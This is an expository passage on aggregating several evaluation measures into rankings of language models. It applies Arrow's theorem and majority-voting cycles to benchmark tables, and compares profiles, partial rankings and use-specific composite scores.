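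Da Silva Vieira and colleagues compared 17 ways of combining five indicators for ten invented countries. Thirteen of the 16 alternatives to the ordinary average produced rankings that correlated at 0.88 or more with the average's ranking. The two countries with extreme profiles changed rank most. One of them, which had the worst environmental scores, ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the method. Without the two methods that derive their weights from the data, it ranged from sixth to last.

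Few of the invented countries score high on some measures and low on others, but this pattern is common in Buchanan and Foster's table, where seven of the 12 models score above 0.95 on both completeness and transitivity and below 0.02 on reflexivity.

### Criteria as voters

Disputes about units would disappear if a composite used only the order of the models on each criterion. Each criterion would then act as a voter. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, apply a famous result about voting to this idea. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with at least two voters and three candidates, no rule can turn every possible set of rankings into one complete and transitive ranking while meeting three conditions:

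- If every criterion ranks X above Y, the overall ranking does too.
- No single criterion always decides the result.
- The order of X and Y depends only on how the criteria rank those two.

Majority voting meets all three conditions but can produce a cycle. This happens with three of Buchanan and Foster's models if completeness, reflexivity and IIA each have a vote:

| | Completeness | Reflexivity | IIA |
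|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 0.586 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.996 | 0.797 | 0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.758 | 0.269 | 0.763 |

GPT-4o Mini beats Gemma on completeness and IIA, Gemma beats Llama on completeness and reflexivity, and Llama beats GPT-4o Mini on reflexivity and IIA. Ranking each pair by which model wins more of these three tests therefore produces an intransitive order.

Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in published results from HELM, a project that reports several measures for each model. They examined 23 models on the 57 subjects of the MMLU exam and found cycles in 51 subjects when they searched sets of three measures drawn from accuracy and efficiency.

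Averaging each model's ranks always gives a transitive order but violates the third condition, because adding a model can reverse the order of two others. On one history exam, Claude 3 Opus ranked third and GPT-3.5 fifth when their ranks for accuracy, speed and brevity were averaged. Adding Llama 2, the least accurate model in the comparison, moved GPT-3.5 to fourth and Claude to fifth. Reversals of this kind occurred in 44 subjects.

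A weighted average of the original scores avoids Arrow's result because it uses the size of each difference as well as the order. But it needs a common unit, so someone has to decide how much transitivity 0.1 of reflexivity is worth. Setting the unit by rescaling each index to the range of the models tested instead violates the third condition again, as Qwen 3 8B's fall from sixth to tenth showed.

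Arrow's theorem covers rules that must work for every possible set of rankings, and real rankings may have more structure. Suppose the models can be lined up so that each criterion ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it on either side. With an odd number of criteria, majority voting then never produces a cycle. For example, if the models are lined up by size, the smallest may rank highest on speed, the largest on accuracy and a mid-sized one on a third criterion.

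Gordienko and colleagues tested many combinations of models and measures and found a transitive majority in 93.7% of cases, compared with 66.6% for random rankings. The figure was 100% with three measures of accuracy, but 80.8% with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. Voting therefore works best when the criteria measure nearly the same thing.

### When one score is enough

A reasonable defence of composites is that they make the weighting explicit. A user who must choose one model for a task still weighs the five separate scores, but without writing the weights down. A published formula at least lets others check the result under different weights.

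Several recent evaluations pass that check. *FinTrace* (2026) averages nine measures to rank 13 models on financial tasks. It reports that using the median instead gives a Kendall correlation of 0.974 with the original ranking and leaves the same models in the top three and the top five. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026) measures how far models change their style of answer when prompted. The same four models led under every composite rule it tried, although the order of the top three depended on the weights.

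*StoreBench* (2026) scores seven models on running an online shop and ranks them under three sets of weights. Only fifth and sixth place change between the rankings. The ranking is stable because its components agree. Reliability alone, which can be calculated from the published scores, puts the same three models on top in the same order, so the stability is not only a result of business results having at least half the weight in every set.

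The correlation between two measures therefore sets a limit on what a composite can do. Sha and Zhao prove that if two standardised scores have correlation ρ, no composite with positive weights can correlate with both of them by more than

√((1 + ρ) / 2)

For BBH and MMLU-Pro, ρ = 0.96 and the limit is 0.99, so the composite loses almost no information. For the ranks on Ajayi and colleagues' two measures, ρ = −0.58 and the limit is 0.46.

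The correlation also depends on which models are compared. Scores in mathematics and on MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, had a correlation of about 0.5 across the whole leaderboard but −0.64 among 188 better-known models. Sha and Zhao attribute much of the difference to model size, because large models tend to do better than small ones on both tests. Similarly, in Mazeika and colleagues' tests, more capable models had firmer preferences and fewer cycles. A composite of those two measures may rank models of very different capability consistently, but not the few similar models a buyer is considering.

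### A profile, a partial ranking or a score for one use

A profile reports each of its criteria separately, so it loses no information about them and shows that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B have different faults. The United Nations' expert group on measures beyond GDP chose this form, presenting a dashboard with no overall index, as da Silva Vieira and colleagues note. But users must still decide which model to choose, and long profiles are hard to compare.

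A partial ranking orders two models only when one dominates the other, and it needs no weights or common units. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (2026) develops a method that uses people's pairwise comparisons of answers to find the models that no other model dominates. The method excludes a model only if another is strictly better on every criterion. Three models remain when the criteria are coding, mathematics and following instructions.

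How many models a partial ranking excludes depends on how it treats ties and how many criteria it uses. In Buchanan and Foster's table, six models remain if a model can dominate another while tying with it on some indices. If it must be strictly better on all four, 11 remain, because so many models tie at 1.000. Each extra criterion makes dominance rarer, so a partial ranking on many criteria may exclude almost nothing.

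Gordienko and colleagues suggest a procedure that narrows the choice further. If majority voting gives a transitive ranking, the user adopts it. If it doesn't, the user picks the model that beats every other. If there is no such model, the user takes the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it, and chooses within the group by whatever matters most for the task. On 80 data sets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning results, the first step was enough for 40, the second for another 21, and the third gave a shorter list for 18 of the remaining 19. For the three models that form a cycle in the last table, the group contains all three, so the user still has to decide what matters most.

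A composite score for one use is built around the decision it will inform. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) recommends a small set of rankings instead of a single global one, so that users' opposite preferences don't cancel out. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) weights tests by their relevance to particular parts of a bank's business. Its rankings under four weighting formulas had correlations above 0.90 with one another.

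Knowing what a composite score will be used for doesn't always determine its weights. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) derives one set of weights for automating work and another for helping people do it. Both sets give the most relevant work activities more weight than the next most relevant. When the two groups were weighted equally, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.88 with the original for helping people, but only 0.33 for automation.

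For some uses, the relevant failure can be measured directly. An equal-weight average of Buchanan and Foster's four indices ranks Llama 3.1 8B first and Gemma 4 31B last. But a client who wants advice on portfolios with a real trade-off between risk and return might care more about how often the order of the list decides the recommendation, and Gemma did best of the seven open-weight models on that measure.
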